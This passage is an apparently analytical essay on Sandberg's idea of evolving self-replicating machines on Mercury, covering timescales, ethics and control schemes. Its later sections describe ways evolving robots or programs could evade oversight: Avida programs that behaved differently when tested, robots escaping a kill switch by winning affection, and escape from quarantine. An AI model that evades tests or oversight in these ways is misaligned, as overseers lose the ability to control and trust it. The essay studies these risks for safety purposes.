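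Numbers help much less when one change depends on another. In the experiment's most famous result, only one of the 12 populations gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. This took about 31,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted that population from frozen samples, only bacteria from later generations evolved the ability again, so it must have depended on earlier mutations.

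On Mercury, each such step would have to spread before the next had much chance of occurring in the same lineage. A lineage that begins with one machine and has a 5 per cent advantage needs about 4,200 years to reach 850 million machines, a thousandth of the population. After that, a second change that occurs once in a billion copies would appear in the lineage about every 12 years. Ten such steps in a row would therefore take about 40,000 years. Larger advantages would shorten this greatly, as with the machines that strip their neighbours and take over in little more than a century.

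Geb gives another reason to doubt that large populations alone will produce complicated machines. Channon found that the complexity of its most complex agents, counted in active "genes", rose only with the logarithm of the limits on population and brain size. He calculated that raising the maximum population from 6,400 to 6.4 quadrillion, and allowing much larger brains, would increase the count from about 16 genes to about 53. By the same formula, a population of 850 billion, the number of machines on a full Mercury, would reach about 41, compared with about 20,000 in mice and humans.

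That extrapolation extends a trend from one program far beyond the data, so it is not a forecast for hardware. But a planet full of machines would not guarantee an inventive ecosystem, and the first few thousand years could well produce little besides thieves, scavengers and taller frames.

### Evolving the designs on a computer

People who want the inventions sooner could evolve designs in simulation and send the results to Mercury. If testing one design takes a computer an hour, 10,000 computers could run a population of 10,000 through 80,000 generations in about nine years. Testing as many designs as a full planet produces machines, 85 billion a year, would take almost ten million computers. But simulation would still produce long chains of small improvements thousands of years sooner than evolution on Mercury.

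Simulated evolution has already produced a design of the kind Sandberg had in mind. Digital Trends describes a satellite antenna produced by an evolutionary algorithm from Jason Lohn, a former NASA scientist. It looked like a "bent paper clip" and worked better than any human design, though people could not understand why. Antennas are a favourable case for simulated evolution because engineers can calculate the behaviour of radio waves very accurately.

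Digging and walking are harder to simulate. Winfield calls the difference between simulated and real performance the "reality gap". Wyder and colleagues measured it by comparing how far their robots crawled in one cycle of movement down a 10-degree slope:

| Robot | Simulated (body lengths per cycle) | Real (body lengths per cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Triangle | 0.34 | 0.06 |
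| Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 0.39 | 0.20 |

In simulation, the triangle was slightly faster than the tetrahedron. On real carpet, the tetrahedron was nearly five times as fast as the triangle, which slid backwards and was more likely to get stuck. An algorithm that selected for speed in simulation would therefore have kept the triangle.

Selection also widens the gap between simulation and reality, because it favours any design that exploits a mistake in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects cases of this, including simulated creatures that gained free energy from errors in the physics. A simulator can also omit useful effects, and evolution in one that left out the side effects in Thompson's chip could never have found his circuit.

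The sensible compromise is to evolve designs mostly in simulation, build the promising ones on Mercury and use their failures to correct the simulator. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project and AutoFac both work this way. This approach needs a factory and perhaps a few hundred robots, none of which has to copy itself. For developing better mining machines, it is a stronger plan than filling a planet with replicators and waiting for them to evolve.

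Some inventions might arise only when billions of machines live off one another for centuries. Simulations can produce such ecologies, as Tierra did, but only from the materials and interactions that a programmer supplies. Machines evolving on Mercury might come to use slag, wrecks or sulphur in ways that no programmer had thought to include, though nobody can say how valuable those uses would be.

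### Gaps that evolution cannot cross

Sandberg accepted that evolution cannot reach a design when many of the steps leading to it would not work, and he gave diamond skeletons, spaceflight and survival on Mercury as examples. An engineer can work through a hundred designs that would fail and build only the one that succeeds, so intelligence has to supply the first machines.

The same limit would apply to the machines after they landed. Whether they could cross a gap would depend on how many changes had to happen together. If each change occurs once in a million copies, as in the example of the better motor, two would take about 12 years to turn up together on a full planet, three would take about 12 million years, and four would take 12 trillion. To cross a gap one change wider in the same time, the population would have to be a million times larger.

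A lineage of Ellery's machines would probably never replace its vacuum tubes with silicon chips, because most of the processes in a chip foundry would be useless to a machine that had only a few of the others. Human engineers made the same change within a few decades because they could invest in equipment long before it paid for itself. The machines' descendants would mostly be variations on the first design, so that design matters for much longer than its builders might expect.

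Evolution may be able to get closer to spaceflight on Mercury than on Earth. Sandberg listed spaceflight among the things evolution cannot reach, which seems right on Earth, where the air slows anything thrown fast. Mercury has no air, and a machine there gains by throwing its offspring to empty ground. Landing a copy 300 kilometres away takes a launch speed of about 1 kilometre a second, and reaching the far side of the planet takes about 3. Every increase in between opens up new territory, so a launcher could improve by small steps, provided the offspring survived the landing. Escaping from Mercury takes about 4.3 kilometres a second, but speeds above 3 would reach no new ground, so selection would not favour them unless the offspring could already live somewhere else.

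## Whether a machine ecosystem is worth having for its own sake

A simulator and a few hundred robots would be a better way to evolve useful inventions than a planet full of replicators. But in 2000 Sandberg called the ecosystems he wanted "a goal in themselves rather than a tool for colonisation", and *A vision* explains why he thought they were worth having.

### The argument of *A vision*

The essay is closer to a manifesto than to a philosophy paper, but its argument comes down to four premises:

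1. Life is any complex system that replicates and evolves, whatever its material.
2. Life has an inherent worth that rock and plasma lack, because it can grow, change and become aware.
3. Every organism is unique, since its genes and surroundings shaped it in a way that will never recur. More life, and stranger life, therefore adds worth.
4. Only intelligent beings can take life to places that it could never reach by itself.

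If all four are true, people have a strong reason to found ecosystems, including machine ones, on dead worlds. Sandberg found the alternative bleak. He wrote that if humanity stayed at home, the brightening Sun would kill most life on Earth in a few hundred million years, and biospheres around other stars would die the same way without ever spreading.

On this view, the machines' worth depends partly on their evolving. If Mercury held 850 billion exact copies of one machine, they would fit the first premise badly, and the third would give almost no reason to want more than one. Sandberg contrasts life with an ordinary tool, which only decays over time. Machines with perfect error correction would be tools in this sense, however many there were, and would lack most of the worth he hoped for.

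### Whether the machines would be alive

Sandberg's definition of life is deliberately broad, so it includes the machines. He also counted newly designed creatures in Titan's ethane seas and software in giant computers as life. Ellery and Eiben define life more narrowly, as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, though they consider this definition inadequate. The word "chemical" might exclude a machine made of magnesium and steel, although a machine that refines its own ore carries out many chemical reactions.

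The word "capable" is harder to interpret. Ellery and Eiben ask whether a replicator is still alive once error-correcting codes protect its file, and they offer three readings. The codes may have removed its capacity to evolve, in which case it is no longer alive. They may have suppressed evolution but left the capacity for it, in which case the machine is alive. Or they may have only slowed evolution, because errors will eventually get through unless a limit on generations stops the population first.

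Ellery and Eiben do not choose between these, and the right answer may depend on how evolution is prevented. A machine that would begin to evolve if its checker broke already has the capacity to evolve, but one so brittle that every mutation is fatal does not. Error-correcting codes without a limit on generations only slow evolution.

If life requires the capacity to evolve, two machines could dig the same rock and build the same copies, yet one would be alive and the other not because errors affect their files differently. It would be odd for much to depend on that difference. Ellery and Eiben mention the mule, which is normally sterile, as the nearest thing in biology to a replicator that cannot evolve, and a mule is obviously alive. Defenders of the definition can reply that it describes lineages, not individuals, but then the worth of an individual machine has to come from something else.

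A broad definition also covers the programs in Tierra, which replicate and evolve. If Sandberg's first two premises are right, Ray destroyed something of inherent worth whenever he ended a run. Sandberg could answer that a program of 80 instructions isn't complex enough to count, but then complexity matters more than replication, and someone has to specify how much is enough.

Some people who want to spread life through the universe would probably leave the machines out. In *Seeding the Universe with Life*, Mautner (2005) argues that humans have the purpose of safeguarding and propagating life forever. He bases this partly on the unity of all life built from cells, genes and proteins, none of which Mercury's machines would contain.

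### An ecosystem in which nothing feels anything

The second premise is the decisive one. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) sorts the possible views of what is valuable for its own sake while discussing a related plan, deliberately seeding lifeless planets with microbes. Anthropocentrists value only human beings for their own sake. Strong biocentrists value every living thing, while weak biocentrists value only some, such as complex or sentient ones. Welfarists ask how good or bad a life is for whoever lives it, so for them a thing that feels nothing has no welfare to count.

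These views differ on a hard hypothetical case. A million years after the first landing on Mercury, machines that mine, scavenge or steal cover the planet, and tall frames compete for light near the poles. New kinds of machine keep appearing. None of the machines feels anything, none of their descendants ever will, and no person ever sees them. Is this better than bare rock?

Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley that seems to suggest a machine ecosystem is worth having for its own sake. The last person on Earth knows that all other life will die out painlessly after her. She could save some of it with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't bother. Sivula expects most people to think she acts wrongly, although no human loses anything. He also cites the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who expects that most people would rather create a living planet than a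 lifeless one, and would rather destroy a lifeless planet than a living one.

Neither test applies well to the hard case. The last person lets something that already exists disappear, whereas declining to land replicators on Mercury destroys nothing. People who imagine a living planet probably also imagine animals, or at least microbes that might become animals, and the hard case rules out both. It is also difficult to picture the machines without imagining someone there who enjoys the sight.

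Sandberg named growth, change and awareness as the things that set life apart, and the hard case is an ecosystem without awareness. Growth and change alone are not impressive, since a fire grows and the weather changes. Unlike a fire, the machines would have a store of working designs built up over thousands of generations. A biologist would love to study it, but that is a reason to want an ecosystem that somebody can study, and it has little bearing on one that nobody ever sees.

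A better argument for the machines starts from uncertainty about the value of extra life. Sivula points out that people who value life may think that more of it is always better, that each addition matters less than the last, or that additions make no difference. None of these views makes extra life bad in itself, so a person who can't decide between them has some reason to add it. By the same reasoning, an unfeeling machine ecosystem has some expected worth, provided its drawbacks are small. It would also be the safest kind of ecosystem to create, because nothing in it could suffer.

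### Snowflakes and meadows

Sandberg calls every organism, even a blade of grass or a bacterium, a unique snowflake, and hopes for a universe filled with a snowstorm of them. The image weakens his case, because snowflakes aren't alive. A snowflake's shape is unique because of its path through a cloud, and a crater is unique for similar reasons. The philosopher Holmes Rolston argues in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986) that no two mountains, canyons or islands are alike, and that every planet and moon has a history that no theory could have predicted in full. So uniqueness can't be what makes life more valuable than rock. Life adds inheritance, which lets each generation build on the differences of the last.

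Sandberg also anticipated the objection that the amount of life doesn't matter. He replied that a single patch of plants in a gravel desert would then be as good as a meadow. He thought the meadow better because it holds more species, recovers better from damage and can feed large animals such as horses.

Most of these are reasons to want variety, and they apply rather well to Mercury. A planet seeded with Earth's bacteria would start out with life that already exists, while evolving machines would be unlike anything that exists. But selection can also reduce variety. If one predator that could also mine replaced every other machine, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, the planet would hold billions of similar machines, and the meadow argument would hardly apply.

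The fourth premise is probably true of Mercury, but it shows only who could found an ecosystem there, not that anyone should. Sandberg's fear that life will otherwise end is a better argument for going to other stars than for settling Mercury. Mercury's machines might outlast life on Earth, but the Sun will eventually expand and engulf them, while Sivula notes that some other stars will shine for trillions of years.

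### Seeds on a new volcanic island

Sandberg expected some readers to dislike his vision because it replaces natural things with artificial ones. He replied that nobody calls it a crime when plants spread to a newly formed volcanic island, and asked whether it would be a crime to scatter the seeds by hand. He thought that human observers might miss the surprise, but that it would make no difference to the plants and rocks. He argued that spreading life across the universe is the same act on a vast scale.

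A seed grows the same way whether the wind or a person dropped it, so it is not enough to object to an ecosystem only because people started it. In *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) discusses the philosopher Robert Elliot, who doubts that engineering can restore the value of damaged nature. Sivula allows that origin might matter, but he asks whether people would value life on Earth less if they learned that an alien civilisation had planted it, and he would be surprised if they did. He concludes that unnaturalness is a weaker objection than the danger of harming native life or spreading suffering.

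Scattering seeds on a volcanic island can be illegal. Surtsey rose from the sea off Iceland in 1963, and Iceland forbids people to bring living things there so that scientists can watch how plants and animals arrive on their own. The ban protects research more than it protects the rocks, but it shows that a barren place can be worth leaving alone for a time.

Seeds would also have reached the island anyway, so a person who scatters them only speeds things up. Sandberg's fourth premise is that no life would ever reach the surface of Mercury and survive there without help, so whoever landed the machines would be responsible for everything that followed. Sandberg partly concedes this when he suggests that created life, unlike born life, may have someone morally responsible for it. Nobody has seen what evolving machines do to a planet either, whereas people know roughly what grass does to an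 island.

### The case for leaving Mercury alone

Some environmental philosophers think that lifeless worlds deserve protection for their own sake. Keekok Lee's 1994 essay *Awe and Humility* argues that nature beyond Earth can have intrinsic value and that an ethics built around Earth's special features may mislead people about other planets. Lindquist (2022) argues that Mars is a wilderness because it is natural, wild and free, and develops a proposal for planetary parks there. Much the same argument could apply to Mercury.

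Rolston gives the fullest version. He thinks that nature is creative long before it produces life, and that people should preserve its "projects of formed integrity", meaning things with enough structure and history to stand out as particular places. He proposes six rules, which ask people to respect places that

- deserve a proper name for what they are
- show exotic extremes of nature
- preserve important history
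- are active or may become creative
- are beautiful
- change how people see the world

The rules conflict over Mercury. Rolston calls the planet a "senile" landscape, which counts against preserving it under his rule about creativity. But he also calls it a museum, because its surface has kept records from the first two and a half billion years of planetary history, so he would protect its richest landscapes. Similarly, on the Moon, he would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on one of the lava plains but not in the crater Tycho.

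Rolston could therefore accept mines on Mercury in chosen places. Sandberg's ecosystem is harder to reconcile with his view, because it would spread over the museum as well. Large craters would survive, but mining across the whole planet would destroy the untouched surface that geologists want to study.

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) discusses a "planetocentric" ethics that would protect planets in proportion to their uniqueness and might limit large-scale alteration of the most unusual ones. The paper does not apply this to Mercury, but a planet that is about 70 per cent metal is arguably unusual. Another objection is that the Moon and other planetary bodies are sacred to some cultures, as *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020) points out. Mercury is visible to the naked eye, and covering it with panels could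 change how bright it looks from Earth.

Supporters of the machines have a reasonable reply, based partly on Rolston. He accepts that people may value a rock less than a tree, and he counts human creativity among the things that deserve respect. If an evolving ecosystem is creative in his sense, his principles would give it considerable value, perhaps more than the ground it consumed. This also helps Sandberg with the hard case, since Rolston's kind of value doesn't require feeling. But anyone who accepts this kind of value must also admit that Mercury already has some.

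The scientific objection is easier to answer, but only by waiting. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) defends seeding distant planets partly because they are too far away to study in detail. Mercury is close enough to study in detail, and nobody has yet examined a sample collected from its surface. Exploring it for a few centuries before the first self-replicating robots land would prevent much of the scientific loss.

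### Suffering among machines

If some of the machines came to feel, a concern about spreading animal life could apply to them too. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) complains that people who want to spread life almost always forget that the animals would have feelings. Many of the animals would suffer from predation, disease and early death. He includes animals in realistic virtual worlds, so he doesn't think that only biological animals can suffer.

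Sivula explains why suffering might outweigh happiness in nature. A trout lays between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season, and only a handful of the young reach adulthood. Of those that live long enough to feel anything, most starve or get eaten. Machines would lose fewer offspring. Each copy takes months of sunlight to build, so selection would favor machines that built copies only where there was room for them. But some machines would still take working ones apart for their parts, and others would slowly run down for lack of power or metal.

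It is unknown whether these machines would feel pain. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that natural selection favours pain directly, because pain steers animals away from injury and punishment seems to guide behaviour better than reward. Machines would also benefit from avoiding heat and thieves, but a thermostat avoids overheating and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. Selection on Mercury might produce machines that feel pain or machines that respond to damage without feeling anything, and there is no agreed way to tell which. Machines that cannot learn would have less use for punishment, but an evolving population might regain the ability to learn.

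The worry has changed Sandberg's advice about a related project, sending microbes to other planets. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a moratorium because sentient animals might eventually evolve there and suffer on an astronomical scale. They cite uncertainty about facts and values, the risk that nobody could undo the result, and the lack of international coordination. In a popular summary, *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg warns that evolution could turn a dead but peaceful planet into a "suffering machine". He adds that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, but does not make clear who leans which way.

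They don't discuss replicators on Mercury, but their reasons apply there too. A population that covered the planet would be extremely hard to recall, and people understand feeling in machines even less well than feeling in animals. Waiting would also sacrifice far less. Centauri Dreams reports their estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach every year, whereas Mercury will still be there in ten thousand years. The main risk of waiting is that humanity might lose the ability to go, which is Sivula's reason for not putting off seeding missions indefinitely.

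Critics of the moratorium reply that all life involves suffering and people still choose to live. Most do, but that is weak evidence about creatures that mostly die young, and Soryl and Sandberg hold that creating a sentient being is good only if it will have a good life. Another objection is that anyone who opposes creating wild animals should also want to exterminate the existing ones. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* answers that it is wrong to conceive a child you intend to abandon, but that doesn't make it right to kill orphans. This comparison makes the first landing on Mercury a more serious decision, because once the machines could feel, switching them off might also be wrong.

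A biocentrist could say that the ecosystem's worth outweighs the suffering. Sivula notes that this will persuade only people who already value the existence of life very highly. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects more strongly, calling it presumptuous to decide that others should live painful lives for the sake of something that does them no good. That objection seems right for machines that suffer badly but doesn't apply to machines that feel nothing, so the case for Sandberg's ecosystem depends heavily on which kind would evolve.

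### Other uses for Mercury

Even a worthwhile ecosystem would take up a planet that people might want for something else. Human energy needs would conflict little with the machines' needs. Mercury receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and humanity uses roughly 20 trillion. Panels with 20 per cent efficiency could supply that much by catching less than a thousandth of the planet's sunlight, leaving the rest to the machines. Getting the power to Earth would be a separate problem.

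Bradbury's shells of computers and the swarm of solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg designed would both require dismantling Mercury for material. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called his idea unreviewed work in progress and told readers to believe it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate, so it is too tentative to treat as a firm plan. But the possible gain is clearly large, since a swarm that surrounded the Sun would catch about two billion times as much light as Mercury does.

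This is awkward for Sandberg because his own values seem to favour the swarm. *A vision* describes dismantling planets to build computers that hold "information ecologies far more complex" than Earth's biosphere. If a meadow is better than a patch, and software can be alive, then Mercury would be better as computers, which would support far more life than a surface for mining machines would. Welfarists might agree if the minds in those computers had good lives.

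His best answer is again that the machines would add variety. Physical machines that live off rock could evolve in ways that software would not, and a solar system with both would be stranger than one with only computers. The builders could get their material from another planet, though Mercury is the most convenient source because of its strong sunlight and weak gravity.

Nobody can build such a swarm today, so an ecosystem might remain undisturbed on Mercury for a very long time. If people later wanted the metal, they would have to destroy something Sandberg regards as alive, and the machines might have spent thousands of years evolving ways to keep their metal.

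## Allowing evolution under control

People could let machines evolve and still keep some control over them by confining them to one world, deciding which variants to build, or setting a goal that determines which variants succeed. These methods leave very different amounts of room for the surprises Sandberg wanted.

### Place, reproduction and direction

Restricting only where the machines can go leaves evolution the most freedom. If the only rule is that nothing may leave Mercury, the machines can still copy themselves, rob one another and split into new kinds, and nobody has to judge which machines are acceptable. The boundary limits only their number, which may matter less than it seems. A crater 10 kilometres across would hold about 900,000 machines at the density of the full planet. By Channon's formula for Geb, the most complex members of a population that size would have about 23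 active genes, compared with about 41 in a population of 850 billion. That is a real loss of complexity if the formula applies to hardware, but people could watch one crater far more easily than a planet.

Controlling reproduction restricts evolution more, because the machines no longer copy themselves. A variant leaves offspring only if the people or plant in charge build them. Stealing metal would not give a machine extra copies, so parasites like those in Tierra would have little to gain. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws a similar contrast in software. An ordinary evolutionary program picks parents centrally, in synchronised generations, and keeps the population constant, whereas self-replicators spread through space and their numbers fluctuate, sometimes falling to zero.

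How open-ended evolution remains under central selection depends on the managers' criteria. Many strange machines will get through if the managers reject only designs that look dangerous, but managers who build only machines with an obvious use will probably reject the early steps towards an innovation like wood.

Controlling the direction of evolution restricts it the most, because a goal fixes what counts as better. Ellery and Eiben describe an unpublished project that evolved the chassis of a planetary rover on a computer, varying features such as the number and size of the wheels and the rover's weight. The project scored each design by how hard the rover could pull, according to a model of wheels on soil. A search like this may find an odd chassis, but it can only find better ways to pull.

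It is also hard to impose a goal on machines that copy themselves. When designs evolve on a computer, their scores determine which ones breed. A machine on Mercury could score badly and still pass on its design, so the designers would need a rule in the file that stops low scorers from copying themselves. Selection would remove that rule, as it would any other limit on copying. Ellery and Eiben leave this problem open, and until somebody solves it, people will be able to steer evolution only where they also control reproduction.

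### The EvoSphere

Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, set out a scheme for controlling reproduction in 2015 and called it the EvoSphere. Ellery and Eiben place it among four ways of producing a robot population:

| | One production centre | Machines copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Ordinary factory | Replicators that do not evolve |
| **Varying copies** | EvoSphere | Replicators that evolve |

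Sandberg's ecosystem belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. The EvoSphere keeps the variation but takes the copying away from the robots. It works in a cycle:

1. A birth clinic builds a robot from its file.
2. In a nursery, the robot learns to use its body. A robot with longer legs than its parents, for instance, may need a different way of walking.
3. Robots that pass go on to a living arena, where they have to do their intended job.
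4. The successful ones become parents. Software mixes the files of two parents, or makes random changes to the file of one, to produce a new file.
5. The new file goes back to the clinic, which is the only place that can turn it into a robot.

The software can mix files freely because a file does nothing until somebody builds the robot it describes. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Evolution* that people could examine each new file and destroy it if it failed a safety test. The production centre also provides a kill switch, because closing it stops all births and therefore evolution, though the robots in the arena carry on working.

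The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, with its RoboFab, is an early attempt to build such a system. Winfield said that creating von Neumann replicators by accident would be "a very bad idea". He told Digital Trends that his team prefers central hardware because it is easy to stop. He described the limited supply of parts as a second safeguard. A factory sent to another planet would have a limited stock of motors, sensors and electronics, so as parts failed, the robots and eventually the RoboFabs themselves would run down. That safeguard would fail if robots could mine the materials for those parts and print them, which Ellery is trying to achieve.

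An EvoSphere could breed better diggers, but central production would keep it too small to produce the enormous number of variants needed for rare accidents to have a chance of occurring.

### How evolving robots could get round their keepers

*Robot Evolution* calls this approach "second order engineering" because people design a process that designs the robots. Eiben and colleagues worry that evolving robots could multiply until they exhaust local resources, do their jobs in harmful ways (such as dismantling houses for the stones), or come to run people's lives, perhaps benevolently. None of this requires human-level intelligence, just as locusts do great damage without it.

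Besides central reproduction, Eiben and colleagues suggest forecasting where evolution is heading and giving the robots safe values, such as not wanting to reproduce on their own. They admit that nobody can yet model the evolution of real robots, but a forecast can be useful without being exact, as weather forecasts are. Robots would also be easier to study than animals. *Real-World Robot Evolution* describes their bodies, brains and behaviour as "more programmable, controllable, and observable". A keeper could log every robot's ancestry, movements and internal signals.

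They expect all of these controls to need constant revision, because the robots may evolve ways round them. A population might manage to reproduce outside the centre. They call this very unlikely and would guard against it by controlling a necessary ingredient. It would be more likely on Mercury, where the factory's own robots would already have most of a replicator's abilities. They think a more realistic risk is that robots would stop sharing their data, so they propose a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. The robots' values can also mutate, so the centre would have to check that each new robot still had them.

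Robots that happened to evolve big eyes or appealing sounds might escape control by winning people's affection and persuading them to provide extra energy or leave the kill switch alone. Something similar could happen on Mercury, even with no people there to see the robots. Sandberg thinks that machine life deserves the same reverence as ordinary life. A keeper who agreed with him would hesitate to end his ecosystem, and would find it harder to stop the better it did. Eiben and colleagues themselves point out that if robots reproduce and have evolved, people may come to see them as a form of life. It is then unclear whether using the switch means turning off a machine or killing something.

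Letting robots evolve also raises the question of who would be responsible for any harm. Eiben and colleagues adopt a test from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that people have meaningful control of a system if it follows human interests and if its behaviour traces back to at least one person who understands how it works and why it matters morally. Monitoring and a kill switch help to meet the first condition, but nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second.

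### Whether partial control is worse than none

Ellery and Eiben conclude by doubting that anyone could fully steer learning or evolution in replicators. They write that "partial control is no control", and they think partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

Taken literally, this can't be right, and their own proposal is evidence against it. The two kill switches and the error-correcting codes at its centre are partial controls, but they still reduce the number of altered machines. Two years later, Eiben recommended indirect controls in *Robot Evolution* while admitting that robots might get round them.

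But the point about illusion is a good one. Suppose an EvoSphere builds 100 robots a year and one in a thousand is dangerous. With no inspection, a dangerous robot gets out about once every ten years. An inspection that catches 99 per cent of them cuts this to once in a thousand years. If the managers trust the inspection enough to expand to 100,000 robots a year, a dangerous robot gets out about once a year, ten times as often as from the small plant with no inspection. The inspection still works as well as before, but it cuts escapes by a factor of 100 while the managers have increased production by a factor of 1,000.

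The same reasoning applies to the decision to land machines on Mercury at all. If governments would refuse machines with no controls but accept machines with a kill switch that sometimes fails, then the machines are there only because of the switch, and it is responsible for all of the remaining risk. If somebody is going to land the machines anyway, the same switch reduces the risk and has almost no downside.

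Partial control can also backfire when no one is overconfident about it, because evolution favors whatever gets past it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop programs in Avida from evolving faster copying. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds rose because programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. After Ofria made those inputs match the ones in the main population, programs evolved that used their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test by luck.

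An EvoSphere with a fixed safety test would likewise select for robots that behave well during the test, whether or not they behave well outside it. The test would be worse than no test if the managers took the results as proof of safety.

### Control and creativity in artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence researchers who want software that keeps inventing without a fixed goal face a version of the same problem. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) attributes it to the designer's indirect control over the agents. The designer wants one thing, the system rewards another, and the agents it produces may pursue something different again. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. The designer of such a system is more like the regulator of an economy than an engineer building a product.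 Sandberg would be in the same position, since he wanted invention but his machines would be rewarded only for making more copies of themselves.

Ecoffet and colleagues find evidence on both sides about whether people can steer such a process. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. At 200 days per generation, Mercury's machines would reach that number in about 16 years. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The obvious difference is that people controlled which foxes bred but not which toads. That favours control over reproduction, and suggests that releasing a new predator on Mercury to thin out the thieves would be risky.

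They offer few confident recommendations. They leave open how to find good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. This question matters especially for hardware, because an EvoSphere has to build a bad design to try it, while a program can try one in a sealed simulation. Human judgement could help but soon becomes too expensive, so they suggest training software to imitate people's preferences.

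*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. The paper supports this with examples rather than a proof. If the paper is right, Mercury has one advantage, because machines that take most of a year to copy themselves give people time to inspect them. Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much each new product may differ from the last. They acknowledge the objection that constraints may either fail or remove the creativity that makes these systems worth having. Their reply, that they want early safety analysis rather than broad limits, doesn't really answer the objection.

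A dispute in 2026 sharpened the distinction between breeding and free evolution. In a paper abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the surroundings. The EvoSphere is a breeder scenario, and Sandberg's Mercury is an ecosystem scenario. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, the three researchers recommend that people have "absolute and complete" control over the reproduction of AI systems.

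The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they had overstated how close such evolution is, but agreed that it would be a grave threat if uncontrolled. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people would have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and could miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports them, since a robot that fails catastrophically on one day in 10,000 would pass a 100-day test 99 times out of 100. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction until somebody makes it measurable.

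### Mercury as a quarantine

Sandberg's own proposal relies on controlling where the robots are, though he never describes it that way. He had already discussed space as a barrier in an August 1997 mailing-list exchange about defences against grey goo. Yudkowsky had suggested that people who fled into space would be safer, because any goo that followed them would lack the resources of a planet. Sandberg agreed, and although he also believed in active shields, he wrote that "space is IMHO the only really proven form of defense against goo".

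"Proven" overstates the case, since nobody had tested any defence against something that did not exist. The plan also isolated people rather than the goo. In his reply in *NANO*, Yudkowsky (1997) imagined moving the whole population of Earth into colonies orbiting the Sun, at least 16 million kilometres from any planet and 160,000 kilometres from one another. Goo could then spread only as scattered spores, which he thought the colonies could fight off. He considered any city on a planet indefensible, because the planet itself might turn into goo. On Mercury, the machines would occupy a planet while people lived elsewhere. Distance would still thin out anything that left, but a spore that reached the Moon would have a whole world of rock to grow on.

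Mercury's gravity would do little to contain the machines. The planet's escape speed is about 4.3 kilometres a second, compared with 11.2 for Earth, and there is no air to slow a launch. Launching a 10-tonne machine off the planet takes about 90 billion joules, which is less than a tenth of the energy needed to build it. Its parent's solar panels could collect that much in 18 days. If the machine accelerated at 100 times Earth's gravity, the launch track would be about 9 kilometres long.

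Reaching a useful destination is harder than escaping Mercury. A machine that barely escapes would orbit the Sun close to Mercury's path. To reach the distance of Earth's orbit without an engine, it would have to leave the surface at about 8.6 kilometres a second even at the best point in Mercury's year, which takes four times the energy of barely escaping. It would then hit the Moon at nearly 10 kilometres a second unless it could brake. The machines would have to evolve a launcher, a way to aim and brakes before any of these gave them an advantage on another world.

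Asteroid impacts could launch machines off Mercury instead. Asteroids strike the planet so fast that much of the debris leaves at several times escape speed. In simulations that Brett Gladman and Jaime Coffey published in 2009, several per cent of the fast debris reached Earth within 30 million years. A 10-tonne miner would not survive such a launch, but a microscopic machine sealed inside a rock might. Large machines would therefore be much easier to quarantine than Sandberg's nanites.

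Visiting spacecraft are a more immediate problem. Machines might strip them for parts, and a lander that took off again with samples might also carry away a small machine or a working fragment. The safest rule would be to let no hardware leave Mercury once it has landed and to send back only data.

A replicator can also leave as data, because a file sent by radio doesn't have to reach escape speed. Sandberg hoped that the machines' solutions would inspire people elsewhere. Studying a new alloy from Mercury and making it in an ordinary foundry would be harmless. Loading an evolved machine's whole file into a factory would be much riskier, because the file would bring the means of copying along with the product. People should take only the product, von Neumann's D, and leave behind the copying machinery, his A, B and C. But evolved files may not divide so neatly, and engineers who couldn't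 tell which part did what, as with Thompson's circuit, would be tempted to copy everything.

### The chance of escape over a thousand years

Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of an escape is p each year and stays the same, the chance of at least one escape in t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

If the quarantine had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, the risk of failure would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 100,000. Nobody knows the real figure. Evolution would need thousands of years to produce much of interest, so the quarantine would have to last at least that long.

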